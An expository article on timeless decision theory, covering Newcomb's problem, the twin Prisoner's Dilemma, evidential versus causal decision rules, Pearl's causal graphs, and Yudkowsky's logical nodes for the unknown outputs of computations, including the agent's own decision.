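# Timeless decision theory and its causal graphs with logical nodes

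## The decision problems and the causal graphs that timeless decision theory starts from

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, set out in forum posts in 2009 and a long paper in 2010. Under TDT, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the abstract computation that produces its decision. The theory is part of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its acts will lead to. Yudkowsky built it from an older dispute among philosophers over a puzzle about two boxes and an older method for drawing causes and effects as a graph, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. TDT adds a variable to such a graph to represent the unknown result of a computation.

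### Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in 1969. Yudkowsky (2010) describes it in *Timeless Decision Theory* as follows. The Predictor, a being with an excellent record of predicting human choices, offers a person two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The Predictor put the million in box B if it expected one-boxing and left box B empty if it expected two-boxing. The Predictor has since left, so nothing the person does now can change the contents. The person has also watched a thousand earlier rounds, in which some people one-boxed and others two-boxed, and the Predictor was right every time.

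| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for two-boxing is that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whichever column the person is in. Suppose box B has no back and a friend standing behind it can see whether it holds a million dollars. Whether or not she sees the million, the person would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Under the principle philosophers call dominance, a person should take an option that is better in every state the world might be in, if the choice has no causal influence on which state that is. The argument for one-boxing is that everyone who took only box B got a million dollars, while everyone who took both boxes got $1,000. Two-boxers don't deny this, but they answer that the Predictor is paying people to be irrational, and that the size of a bribe has no bearing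 on whether accepting it is good reasoning.

In Nozick's original problem, the Predictor also leaves box B empty for anyone it expects to decide by tossing a coin. Yudkowsky drops this condition and assumes that the Predictor can also foresee how the coin lands, so only the agent's choice matters, however it is made.

The Prisoner's Dilemma raises the same difficulty with a second player in place of the Predictor. Two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or to defect. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, orders the four possible payoffs u4 > u3 > u2 > u1 and suggests reading the indices as sample utilities. With those numbers the game looks like this, the other player's payoff standing in parentheses:

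| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 (3) | 1 (4) |
| Defect | 4 (1) | 2 (2) |

Defection dominates because a player who defects gets 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 2 instead of 1 against a defector. If both players reason this way, they get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. "One-shot" means that they play only once, so neither can earn a reputation or face retaliation.

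In the ordinary version, the players know almost nothing about each other, which Altair thinks is a large part of why people cannot agree on the right move. The twin version removes that ignorance by making the other player an exact copy of the first, with the same memories and habits of reasoning, facing the same choice in an indistinguishable room. Barring a malfunction, the two copies will do the same thing, so only the outcomes (3, 3) and (2, 2) are possible. Like the contents of box B, the twin's choice is perfectly correlated with the agent's own, but neither copy's choice has any effect on the other's.

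### Expected utility and the two rival rules

Both camps in the dispute accept the same general rule, that a rational agent picks an act with the highest expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent values it, and an act's expected utility is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who gives chocolate ice cream a utility of 10, vanilla 5 and nothing 0 should give up a 10% chance of chocolate (worth 1) for a 30% chance of vanilla (worth 1.5), and a 90% chance of vanilla (4.5) for a 50% chance of chocolate (5). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied axioms for the rule in 1944. The rule doesn't specify what the agent values, which need not be its own happiness. The scale is also arbitrary, since multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to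 them, doesn't change the agent's preferences.

The recipe calls for the probability of each outcome given the act, and there are two ways to understand "given". Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) part at this point. Writing u(o) for the utility of outcome o and a for the act:

EDT: expected utility of a = Σ u(o) · p(o | a)

CDT: expected utility of a = Σ u(o) · p(o | do(a))

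The sum runs over all outcomes. The conditional probability p(o | a) is p(o and a) divided by p(a), which is how often the outcome occurs among the cases in which the act occurs. By contrast, p(o | do(a)) is the probability of the outcome if one sets the act to a by intervening, regardless of what would otherwise have caused the act. A follower of EDT therefore chooses the act that would be the best news, and a follower of CDT chooses the act with the best expected effects.

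Newcomb's problem shows how much hangs on this. Suppose that in the past half the players one-boxed and half two-boxed, and the Predictor was always right. Then the combination "one-boxed, box full" has a frequency of 50%, "two-boxed, box empty" also has 50%, and the two mixed combinations have none. Conditioning on one-boxing gives a full box with probability 0.5/0.5 = 1, and conditioning on two-boxing gives a full box with probability 0. The causal theorist reasons that the contents are already settled, and therefore uses a single probability, q, for a full box whichever act is under consideration. Taking utility to be proportional to money:

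| | p(full) if one-boxing | p(full) if two-boxing | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 1 | 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| CDT | q | q | $1,000,000 · q | $1,000,000 · q + $1,000 |

EDT favours one-boxing by $999,000, and CDT favours two-boxing by $1,000 whatever the value of q. Yudkowsky sets q to zero, reasoning that agents who know they follow CDT will expect the Predictor to have foreseen two-boxing.

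The two rows have the same payoffs u(o) and the same instruction to maximise, so, as Yudkowsky points out, the rules disagree only about the probabilities. An experiment cannot settle this disagreement, because an agent performs only one of the acts open to it and the rules differ over what would have followed from the others. For example, a causal agent who foresees its own two-boxing correctly expects to find $1,000.

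### Pearl's causal graphs

Finding p(o | do(a)) requires an account of what causes what, because a table of frequencies doesn't contain its value. Causal theorists have offered several such accounts. James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) uses probabilities of counterfactuals and draws no causal arrows. Yudkowsky instead uses the account in Pearl's *Causality* (2000), which he introduces through a small study of slippery sidewalks.

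The study has five variables: the season (X1), rainfall (X2), whether the sprinkler is on (X3), how wet the sidewalk is (X4) and how slippery it is (X5). An arrow from one variable to another stands for a direct influence. Arrows run from the season to rainfall and the sprinkler, from rainfall and the sprinkler to wetness, and from wetness to slipperiness. No chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it.

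By the rules of probability alone, any distribution over these five variables satisfies

p(season, rain, sprinkler, wetness, slipperiness) = p(season) · p(rain | season) · p(sprinkler | season, rain) · p(wetness | season, rain, sprinkler) · p(slipperiness | season, rain, sprinkler, wetness)

This is a tautology and carries no information about sidewalks. The graph adds a substantive claim, namely that each factor needs to mention only the variable's parents:

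p(season, rain, sprinkler, wetness, slipperiness) = p(season) · p(rain | season) · p(sprinkler | season) · p(wetness | rain, sprinkler) · p(slipperiness | wetness)

Yudkowsky assigns a 25% chance that it is summer, an 80% chance that a summer day is dry, a 30% chance that the sprinkler is on in summer, a 99% chance that the sidewalk is then wet, and an 80% chance that a wet sidewalk is slippery. The probability of all five together is their product, about 4.8%.

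Observation could refute the shorter formula, which implies that once an observer knows whether it is raining and whether the sprinkler is on, the season gives no further information about how wet the sidewalk is. Rain and sprinkler together are said to *screen off* the season from wetness. Wetness likewise screens off the season from slipperiness. If equally wet sidewalks were more slippery in winter than in summer, the graph would be missing an arrow.

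A graph of this kind can also take the form of a short computer program, in which each variable receives its value from a fixed function of its parents and one background term:

X1 ← f1(u1)
X2 ← f2(X1, u2)
X3 ← f3(X1, u3)
X4 ← f4(X2, X3, u4)
X5 ← f5(X4, u5)

These are the structural equations, and their functions are deterministic. All the randomness comes from the terms u1 to u5, which stand for whatever the model leaves out. The arrow means assignment, as in a programming language. An assignment cannot be reversed like an algebraic equation, because computing wetness from rain is a different mechanism from computing rain from wetness.

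The factorisation holds only if the background terms are independent of one another, so that p(u1, u2, u3, u4, u5) is the product of the five separate probabilities. Yudkowsky calls this requirement the Markov condition and uses a dice example to show what goes wrong without it. Someone rolls a die, writes the result on two slips, and sends one sealed slip to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. At each place a confederate rolls a fresh die and adds the number on the slip. A careless modeller draws one graph for Mongolia, from the local die to the local sum, and a separate one for Neptune, and treats the number on the slip as background noise in both. Because no path connects the two graphs, the sums are independent in the model, and a sum of 10 in Mongolia with a sum of 4 on Neptune has a probability of 1 in 144. That combination is impossible, because a sum of 10 requires at least a 4 on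 the slip, and the sum on Neptune must then be at least 5.

The graph is wrong because it treats one number as two separate background terms. Fixing it means making the number on the slip a variable, with an arrow to each sum. Given that number, the sums are independent again. An observer who learns one sum can revise an estimate of the other without anything travelling from Mongolia to Neptune. More generally, an unexplained correlation is a sign that the graph is incomplete. If two coins in distant places gave the same sequence of heads and tails for a thousand tosses, nobody would accept that it was chance. Yudkowsky later relies on this principle when he argues that graphs need variables for the results of calculations.

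### Seeing and doing

Rain and wet sidewalks are correlated, but the correlation alone doesn't show why. Rain might cause wet sidewalks, wet sidewalks might cause rain, or a third factor might cause both. Interventions can distinguish these possibilities. Pouring water on the sidewalk doesn't make it rain, so wet sidewalks don't cause rain. Seeding the clouds to make it rain does wet the sidewalk, so rain causes wet sidewalks and no third factor is needed to explain the correlation.

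Pearl's do-operator turns such an intervention into a rule for altering the graph. To compute the effects of do(X4 = wet), delete every arrow into X4 and hold X4 at "wet". In the structural equations this means striking out the line for X4 and writing X4 ← wet. In the product, the factor for X4 disappears:

p(season, rain, sprinkler, slipperiness | do(wet)) = p(season) · p(rain | season) · p(sprinkler | season) · p(slipperiness | wet)

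The probabilities for the season, the rain and the sprinkler stay the same, and only the probability of slipperiness changes. Cutting arrows in this way is usually called surgery.

As a simplified example, suppose that on a summer day there is a 20% chance of rain and a 30% chance that the sprinkler is on, and that the sidewalk is wet exactly when at least one of these has happened. The chance of a wet sidewalk is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44%. Someone who sees that the sidewalk is wet should raise the probability of rain from 20% to 0.20/0.44, or about 45%, while someone who makes it wet with a bucket should leave that probability at 20%.

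EDT and CDT differ in the same way on Newcomb's problem. In the causal theorist's graph, one arrow runs from the person's state of mind at seven o'clock to the Predictor's forecast, and another runs from the forecast to the contents of box B. A third runs from the state of mind to the act at eight. Because the act and the contents of box B share a cause, the act is evidence about the contents, and EDT counts that evidence. CDT treats the act as an intervention and cuts the arrow from the state of mind to the act. The act is then no longer evidence about the contents, so CDT calculates that two-boxing yields $1,000 more, the amount in box A.

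The cut has the same result in the twin dilemma. Setting one's own move does not change the probability p that the twin cooperates. With the sample utilities, cooperating is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p and defecting is worth 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p, so defecting is better by 1 for every p. An evidential agent expects the twin's move to always match its own, so it compares 3 for cooperating with 2 for defecting and cooperates.

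Altair uses these graphs to describe all three theories in one scheme. Each theory maximises the same sum, but they differ in how they treat the graph before reading the probabilities from it. EDT uses the graph unchanged, CDT cuts the arrows into the agent's act, and TDT adds a variable for the computation that produces the act and cuts the arrows into that variable instead.

### From a forum post to a paper

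People knew of timeless decision theory before Yudkowsky had written it up. In August 2009 Wei Dai, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, asked him why he had not mentioned earlier that the theory was mainly about logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, such as the product of two given numbers. People had spent a lot of time guessing what the theory was. Yudkowsky (2009) replied in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* with a list of starting ideas from which a well-prepared reader might reconstruct it. He thought a proper explanation would take a small book, and he doubted that writing it was the best use of his time.

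In the post, Yudkowsky estimated that the theory, with its graphs set up correctly, solved 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature, but he left out the worked examples. He also conceded that he had no full account of how to draw the graphs when computations depend on one another, or reason about one another without running an exact simulation. He thought Dai and Vladimir Nesov might already have solved another open problem with what they called updateless decision theory.

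The Singularity Institute in San Francisco, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then published the paper in 2010. In the abstract, Yudkowsky claims that TDT one-boxes in Newcomb's problem but agrees with CDT in "Solomon's Problem", which he illustrates with a gene that both inclines people to chew gum and gives them throat abscesses. He also claims that TDT achieves mutual cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, though a longer version of the abstract limits this to "certain circumstances". He adds that evidential and causal agents, if they could rewrite themselves, would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems. Yudkowsky separates the graphs from the decision rule, so a reader can accept his way of drawing the problems and still reject his advice on what to do in them.

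Yudkowsky keeps these promises unevenly. The first 56 pages of the paper contain no graphs and are mostly an argument for taking one-boxing seriously. He spends about two pages on the decision procedure itself, where he postpones the formal algorithm to make room for further refinements, and the paper ends without it. None of the thirteen section titles mentions the Prisoner's Dilemma. Altair's much shorter paper for MIRI, which aims to justify cooperation between similar players, is a better source for a step-by-step treatment of that case.

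## Logical nodes: the unknown result of a calculation as a variable in a causal graph

Yudkowsky extends Pearl's causal graphs in two steps. Pearl's sidewalk graph represents uncertainty about physical facts, such as whether it rained. The first step adds uncertainty about the results of calculations, and Yudkowsky argues for it using an example of two machines that make no decisions. The second step adds the agent's own decision.

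### Two calculators

One calculator is in Mongolia and another is on Neptune. At 5 p.m. on Tuesday each will multiply 678 by 987 and display the result, and they are so far apart that no signal could pass between them in time. Beforehand, an observer inspects both calculators transistor by transistor and confirms that they work and hold the same two numbers. The observer doesn't do the multiplication, but learns from a trustworthy source that the answer is either 669186 or 669168.

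The observer has no reason to favour one number over the other, and so should give each calculator a 50% chance of showing 669186. The observer should also be certain that the displays will match, so the chance that both show 669186 is also 50%.

An ordinary causal graph gives other figures. Let CM and CN be the states of the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune, and OM and ON their displays. The obvious common cause is F, the factory that built both machines. Arrows run from F to CM and CN, and from each calculator to its own display. The factory explains why the machines are alike, but the observer has already inspected them, and after that nothing about the factory bears on the displays. The graph therefore implies

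p(OM, ON | CM, CN) = p(OM | CM, CN) · p(ON | CM, CN)

The chance that both show 669186 comes out as 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4, which is wrong.

A different physical cause in place of the factory would not help, as Altair proves. Call the common cause c, the states of the two machines s1 and s2, and their outputs o1 and o2. The joint probability of states and outputs is the sum, over all values of c, of

p(o1 | s1) · p(o2 | s2) · p(s1 | c) · p(s2 | c) · p(c)

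The first two factors don't contain c, so they come out of the sum, and the rest adds up to p(s1, s2). Dividing by p(s1, s2) leaves p(o1 | s1) · p(o2 | s2), so the outputs are independent once the observer knows both states. Altair also gives a version of the example in which the machines have no common factory. Mayan engineers build a multiplier from cords and pegs, cartographers in Song-dynasty China automate the abacus, and both groups happen to enter the same two six-digit numbers. Someone who relied on the ordinary graph and saw that the third digit of the Chinese result was odd would still give a 50% chance that the third digit of the Mayan result was even.

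What has gone wrong is a breach of the Markov condition, the requirement that the background terms be independent. If the graph has no variable for the product, the observer's ignorance of the product has to go into the background terms of the two displays, and it is the same ignorance in both. The first graph of the dice example had the same fault, and the repair is the same too. Yudkowsky adds a variable OP for the output of 678 × 987 itself and draws an arrow from it to each display:

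F ← f1(u1)
CM ← f2(F)
CN ← f3(F)
OP ← f4(u4)
OM ← f5(OP, CM)
ON ← f6(OP, CN)

The term u1 stands for what the observer doesn't know about the factory and u4 for the observer's ignorance of the product, and these two are independent. The other four variables have no background terms. A calculator's state now settles only how its display depends on OP, and a calculator in working order simply shows OP's value. Summing over the two possible products gives

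p(both show 669186 | CM, CN) = 1/2 · 1 · 1 + 1/2 · 0 · 0 = 1/2

p(Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune 669168 | CM, CN) = 1/2 · 1 · 0 + 1/2 · 0 · 1 = 0

Yudkowsky checks the repaired graph against four bets. He would eagerly pay for the first two, refuse the third, and take the fourth, which he calls free money. The last two columns show what each bet is worth on average under each graph.

| The bet pays | Price | Value with OP | Value without OP |
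|---|---|---|---|
| $10 if Mongolia shows 669186 | $1 | $5 | $5 |
| $10 if Neptune shows 669168 | $1 | $5 | $5 |
| $100 if Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168 | $0.10 | $0 | $25 |
| $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669186 or Neptune shows 669168 | $2 | $2.10 | about $1.58 |

The graphs give the same probabilities for each display on its own, so the first two bets don't distinguish between them. On the other two bets, someone who trusted the ordinary graph would pay up to $25 for a ticket that cannot win and would turn down a certain profit of ten cents.

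### What the new variable stands for

OP is a logical node, a variable for the unknown output of a computation. Yudkowsky distinguishes a computation from an algorithm. An algorithm, such as "multiply by X", is a template whose output depends on its inputs and on parameters like X. Setting X to 987 and the input to 678 gives a computation, which has exactly one output. If the calculator on Neptune were set to 678 × 988 instead, it would run the same algorithm as the one in Mongolia but a different computation, and an arrow from OP to its display would be a mistake. Yudkowsky assumes that a computation gives the same output wherever and whenever it runs, and he warns that confusing computations with algorithms could lead to paradox.

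Altair keeps the two displays as separate variables, even though both show the same product, because they are separate physical objects and one of the machines may have a faulty carry mechanism. Suppose that stray radiation gives each calculator an independent 1% chance of showing the wrong one of the two candidates. Then both show 669186 about 49% of the time, and they disagree about 2% of the time. For an observer who knows the product, a fault in one display is no evidence of a fault in the other, as the Markov condition requires.

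The node is also latent, meaning that nobody can observe it directly. An observer can learn its value only by looking at something it has an arrow to, such as a pocket calculator that multiplies the same two numbers. If the calculator shows 669186, the observer can infer OP, and from OP what will appear in Mongolia and on Neptune. Mental arithmetic and sums on paper are also physical processes that an observer trusts to match the abstract result. Yudkowsky therefore recommends making every node of this kind latent.

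Ignorance of a product is a case of logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) distinguishes this from empirical uncertainty with the example of a computer whose program an onlooker knows. The onlooker may be unsure of the output because they didn't see the coin toss that determined the input, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and they haven't worked it out. Only the second uncertainty can be resolved by thinking. An observer of the two calculators can likewise go from 50% to certainty without looking at anything, by noticing that the product must end in 6 because 8 × 7 = 56.

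Yudkowsky distinguishes the two kinds by what someone can still learn after a complete inspection. Someone who has fully observed the physical set-up of a die roll can learn nothing more about the roll from distant events, but after fully observing a calculator, they can still learn what it will display by looking at a calculator on another planet. The calculator example applies only to reasoners with limited computing power. A logically omniscient agent, which knows everything that follows from its beliefs, would already know the display from the wiring and would not need OP.

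In a large graph, Altair would find every variable that is the result of a calculation, group those that come from the same calculation, and give each group a logical node as a parent. He concedes that there is no algorithm yet for deciding when and where to add such nodes. He also points out that if the universe is deterministic, every probability could count as uncertainty about what the laws of physics imply, and it is then unclear which unknowns belong in logical nodes and which in ordinary background terms. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, found it unclear how to encode logical relations in a graph at all. The calculator example avoids these difficulties because, by stipulation, both machines carry out the same computation.

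### Can a fixed number have a probability?

Some statisticians would reject the example's starting probability of 50%. They would say that the product of 678 and 987 is a fixed number that either equals 669186 or doesn't, so it makes no sense to assign a probability to it.

Yudkowsky first replies with a point from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who noted that the standard examples of random events are rarely physically random. If someone draws a ball from a churning barrel of 30 red and 10 white balls, the positions and collisions of the balls may well determine which one comes out. The 75% chance of red measures the person's ignorance of those details. Yudkowsky adds that he tossed a coin to decide which of the two candidates to print first. He asks whether an objector who won't give 669186 a probability of 50% would at least give a 50% probability to the number printed first being correct.

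Yudkowsky has another reply that applies only to decisions. Suppose a person must choose between two gambles. In G1, the person is shot if the product is 669186. In G2, the person is shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, so the probability of being shot is 15/16. Yudkowsky thinks that a sensible person who hasn't done the multiplication would choose G1, and that a long series of such choices would reveal a degree of belief very close to 50%. He also used a coin toss to decide which number to use in G1. The toss picked the true product, so anyone who chose G1 would be shot, but G1 was still the better choice given what the person knew.

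The gambles show that an agent who has to act needs some number to represent its ignorance of a product, but they don't show that such numbers can obey the ordinary laws of probability. Yudkowsky claims too much when he applies the Dutch book argument to the product. According to that argument, a person whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is bound to lose money. But Garrabrant and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, point out that the argument in its classical form requires logical omniscience, because a bookie can exploit a single logical fact that the customer doesn't know. Someone who pays 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the product is 669168 is certain to lose the money to anybody who can multiply, so by the Dutch book standard the 50% is itself an error.

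The laws of probability imply the same conclusion without any betting. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. In the logician's sense of "implies", any statement implies every true one, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies every true statement of arithmetic. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

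Yudkowsky acknowledges that one of OP's two values describes a world that could not exist. He says the graph combines uncertainty about possible worlds with uncertainty about "impossible possible worlds", an idea he credits to a 1970 work by the philosopher M. J. Cresswell. In one such world, 678 × 987 is 669168, which an observer who hasn't done the multiplication can't rule out. This causes no problem within the graph, because OP is just a variable with two values and nothing forces it to agree with the rest of arithmetic. The conflict with probability theory returns when someone tries to assign degrees of belief to all arithmetic statements at once.

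### Does the node make mathematics a cause?

In the repaired graph, arrows run from an abstract product to the symbols on a screen. Yudkowsky uses these arrows only to express that uncertainty about a computation shows "causelike behavior": it follows the same rules of dependence, inference and screening off as uncertainty about causes. He warns against reading them literally, as a claim that a number changes the physical world. Fundamental physics contains no calculators either, yet a graph with a node labelled "calculator" makes good predictions. He requires only that OP be useful in the same way, and he takes no position on whether computations exist in some Platonic realm.

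Philosophers who study explanation have also put mathematical facts into structural equations. *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* uses such equations to model how the physical world would differ if mathematics were changed in impossible ways. It aims to extend an account of causal explanation to non-causal cases, in which a mathematical fact helps to explain a physical one. *Mathematical Causation* uses the same kind of model to argue instead that a mathematical constraint on the world is causal, because it has the structure of a causal relation and behaves like one under intervention. On this view, it is less mysterious how people can know about mathematical objects, since those objects have effects.

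The observer can ignore this dispute, because the probabilities in the calculator graph, and therefore the bets, are the same on either view. Yudkowsky's reading is enough as long as the observer only learns things, since not knowing the product explains why one display is evidence about the other. That ignorance explains less about an intervention on the node. Setting OP to 669168 means asking what would happen if the product were 669168, which it isn't, and we can't answer that by pointing to the observer's ignorance.

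### Where the odds come from

The graph shows how belief about a product should spread to the displays, but it doesn't determine how strong that belief should be initially. Yudkowsky treats this question as separate from the decision procedure and writes that, for the moment, "ask a human mathematician" will do. Altair likewise leaves it to some other process, presumably the one that builds the causal graph, and lists the probability of conjectures in general as an open problem. The difficulty is easy to miss in the example because there are two candidates and no reason to prefer either, whereas most conjectures lack this symmetry.

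Garrabrant and colleagues at the same institute published the best-developed answer in 2016. They treat each sentence of formal arithmetic as a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a sentence is the share's price, which can change each day. Meanwhile, a slow process proves one theorem after another. Their *logical induction criterion* requires, roughly, that no trader who risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from these prices with a strategy that a computer can generate in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps needed to generate the strategy grows only moderately as the days go by.

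This weakened Dutch book argument removes the objection to the 50%. A bookie who has done the multiplication can still win 50 cents, but no efficient strategy can keep winning without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to compute prices that meet the criterion. For any single trader, there are prices at which it doesn't want to trade. Their algorithm merges a growing list of traders into one and sets each day's prices so that the merged trader doesn't want to trade.

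Many reasonable properties follow from the criterion. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, the probability the algorithm assigns to "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10% as n grows. Its probabilities also come to fit the logical relations between sentences before anyone can prove them. For instance, when two claims about a program's output exclude each other, their probabilities should add up to no more than 1 even if nobody has run the program. A logical node needs beliefs of this kind. The algorithm meets twelve of the seventeen requirements that Garrabrant and colleagues collected from earlier writers.

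It fails two others that matter for an agent making a decision, because it wastes computing power and cannot focus on the questions the decision depends on. Its good properties appear only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, so they do little to constrain the odds for a particular product on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

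Part of the difficulty is unavoidable, because no computable probability function over the sentences of arithmetic gives every theorem a probability of 1, as Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. If such a function existed, a computer could go through the sentences in order and accept each sentence or its negation, always keeping the probability of everything accepted so far above zero. This would produce a computable, complete and consistent theory of arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. The closest alternative is a function that a computer can approach through an endless series of guesses, with no way to tell at any stage how far off the current guess is or whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues judge this useless for finite reasoners.

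They suggest using probabilities over impossible worlds, understood here as sets of sentences that may contradict one another. An agent would no longer have to know every theorem, but if it had learned A and that A implies B, it would have to be certain of B. This research proposal revives Cresswell's idea, but an earlier result poses a problem for it. In *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, Elliott (2019) found that, on weak assumptions about which worlds there are, most of the propositions that can be built from possible and impossible worlds are in an important sense inexpressible.

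Logical induction still has support. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, recommends it for a program that meets an unfamiliar program and must estimate whether the other will cooperate before it can prove either outcome. Other recent work is closer to Yudkowsky's stopgap and starts from how mathematicians reason. *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) describes a mathematician as having degrees of confidence in a network of statements linked by logical implication. Proving a consequence of a conjecture raises confidence in the conjecture, and disproving one lowers it. Checking a special case can also be informative, even though its result was never in doubt in itself, because it reduces uncertainty about the conjecture.

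We can now also ask a machine instead of a human mathematician. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), the language model ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated how likely it was to resolve each of a list of conjectures, 92 of which were still open at the time. It then produced answers to 11 of the 92, and 9 of these were genuine solutions. However, these forecasts give the probability that the model will find a proof or a counterexample, while a logical node needs the probability that the statement is true.

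## The agent's own decision as a logical node, and the rule for choosing

In the second step of his extension, Yudkowsky adds the agent's own decision to the graph in the same way as the product that the two calculators compute. He argues first that a decision belongs in the graph as a variable with its own causes, and then that this variable is the output of a computation.

### Decisions have causes

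Pearl's surgery removes every arrow into the variable that someone sets. If that variable is a person's act, the graph seems to show an act with no causes. Yudkowsky points out that nobody thinks of other people's acts this way. We expect a starving person in the desert to accept water and a steak, and someone to be more likely to bend down for a $50 bill than for a $1 bill. These predictions succeed because decisions depend on what people want and what they see.

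Pearl's method is compatible with this. When someone wets the sidewalk with a bucket, surgery removes the arrows into the sidewalk's wetness, but the wetness still has a cause in the person with the bucket. In a 1988 book, Pearl drew that person's decision as a separate variable. If its value is "idle", the wetness depends on the rain and the sprinkler as usual, and if its value is "make it wet", the sidewalk is wet regardless of either. This gives the same probabilities as surgery, but the decision variable has no parents, so the puzzle now applies to the decision instead of the wetness.

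A variable without parents can still have causes in the world. The season has no parents in the sidewalk graph, although the tilt of the Earth's axis produces it. The graph can omit the tilt as long as the tilt affects the sidewalk only through the season, which is the Markov condition again. Human decisions often fail this test. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether wetting the sidewalk affects the rain, and decides each day whether to pour water. The researcher may well wait until the rain stops, and the records will then link pouring with dry weather for a reason unrelated to the effects of pouring.

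Tossing a coin solves the problem, and medical researchers assign patients to treatments by chance for the same reason. Yudkowsky argues that the assignment need not be truly random. A nearby physicist with good software might be able to predict the coin, and a pseudo-random program is deterministic, but either will do if its causes are unrelated to the patients' health. But no medical journal would accept a trial that reused a perfectly random series of tosses that had already assigned the same patients in a trial of another drug. He says the coin "Markovizes" the experiment rather than randomising it. Researchers who prefer a coin to their own judgment are already treating their decisions as effects of causes that might also affect the result.

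A causal decision theorist can accept all of this, since cutting the arrows into an act when choosing doesn't imply that the act is uncaused. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that an agent should describe itself with the same graph it would use for anyone else in its position, including the arrows into the decision.

### Decisions as outputs of a computation

The calculators needed a logical node because two machines carried out the same computation. Less obviously, a human decision could also have two instantiations, and Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment from *Mind Children* (1988), a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, to show how. Tiny machines replace a brain's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same work, until a computer can read out the whole mind and run it. Yudkowsky needs only an agent, whom he calls Andy, whose mind and surroundings others can copy exactly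 and run again, so he doesn't have to settle the disputed question of whether the result is still the same person. He assumes that pseudo-random numbers replace heat fluctuations in the neurons, because real fluctuations could make the copies diverge. Readers who object to copying humans may imagine a species built from deterministic parts.

Suppose two copies of Andy sit in identical rooms and hear the same question. An observer who has inspected both completely, but hasn't worked out what either will answer, is still certain that their answers will match. The inspection has screened off the physical causes that the copies share, so the graph needs a logical node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with an arrow to each answer. It needs the same node if the observer is Andy, because he may know his own design in full and still not know what he will decide until he finishes deciding.

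Gary Drescher, who had proposed his own decision theory, wondered whether this begs the question, since the copies' answers change along with the agent's only because someone drew the graph that way. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, replies that the rules for causal graphs require this structure, as they did for the calculators. The two answers stay correlated after a complete inspection, so they must have a common ancestor the observer hasn't seen, and the unknown output is the only remaining candidate. Yudkowsky invites anyone who disagrees to produce another graph that fits the facts.

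This is a good argument about what Andy should believe, but it doesn't establish what he should do. A causal decision theorist could include the logical node in the graph, use it to predict other people, and still cut the arrows into the physical act when choosing. The rule for choosing therefore needs a separate defence.

### The recipe and the formula

Yudkowsky describes the rule in one sentence of prose. The agent works out how good the universe would be if its decision computation had each possible output, and returns the output for which the universe would be best. Turning this into a procedure means combining the paper with two other texts. Altair explains how to group the computations, and *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* adds the instruction to condition on the computation's starting state. Together they give the following steps:

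1. List the physical processes that bear on the outcome, including the agent's own, and connect them in an ordinary causal graph.
2. Find the processes that carry out computations, and group those that carry out the same one.
3. Give each group a logical node, with an arrow to every process in the group.
4. Mark the node for the computation that is producing the agent's present decision. Call it L.
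5. Condition on s, the known starting state of that computation.
6. Take each option a in turn, cut any arrows into L, and set L to a.
7. Recompute every variable downstream of L, meaning every variable that one can reach from L by following arrows.
8. Output the option with the highest expected utility.

As a formula:

TDT: U(a) = Σ u(o) · p(o | do(L = a), s)

Altair counts each complete state of the graph as an outcome. This formula is a reconstruction and appears in neither the 2010 paper nor the posts. The closest earlier version is a line in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which has "this computation" where the reconstruction has L. That computation is the one that evaluates the formula, so the formula refers to itself. Yudkowsky calls this a "Godelian diagonal", after the technique the logician Kurt Gödel used to construct a sentence of arithmetic about its own provability.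 Otherwise, the rule has the same form as CDT's, with L in place of the physical act.

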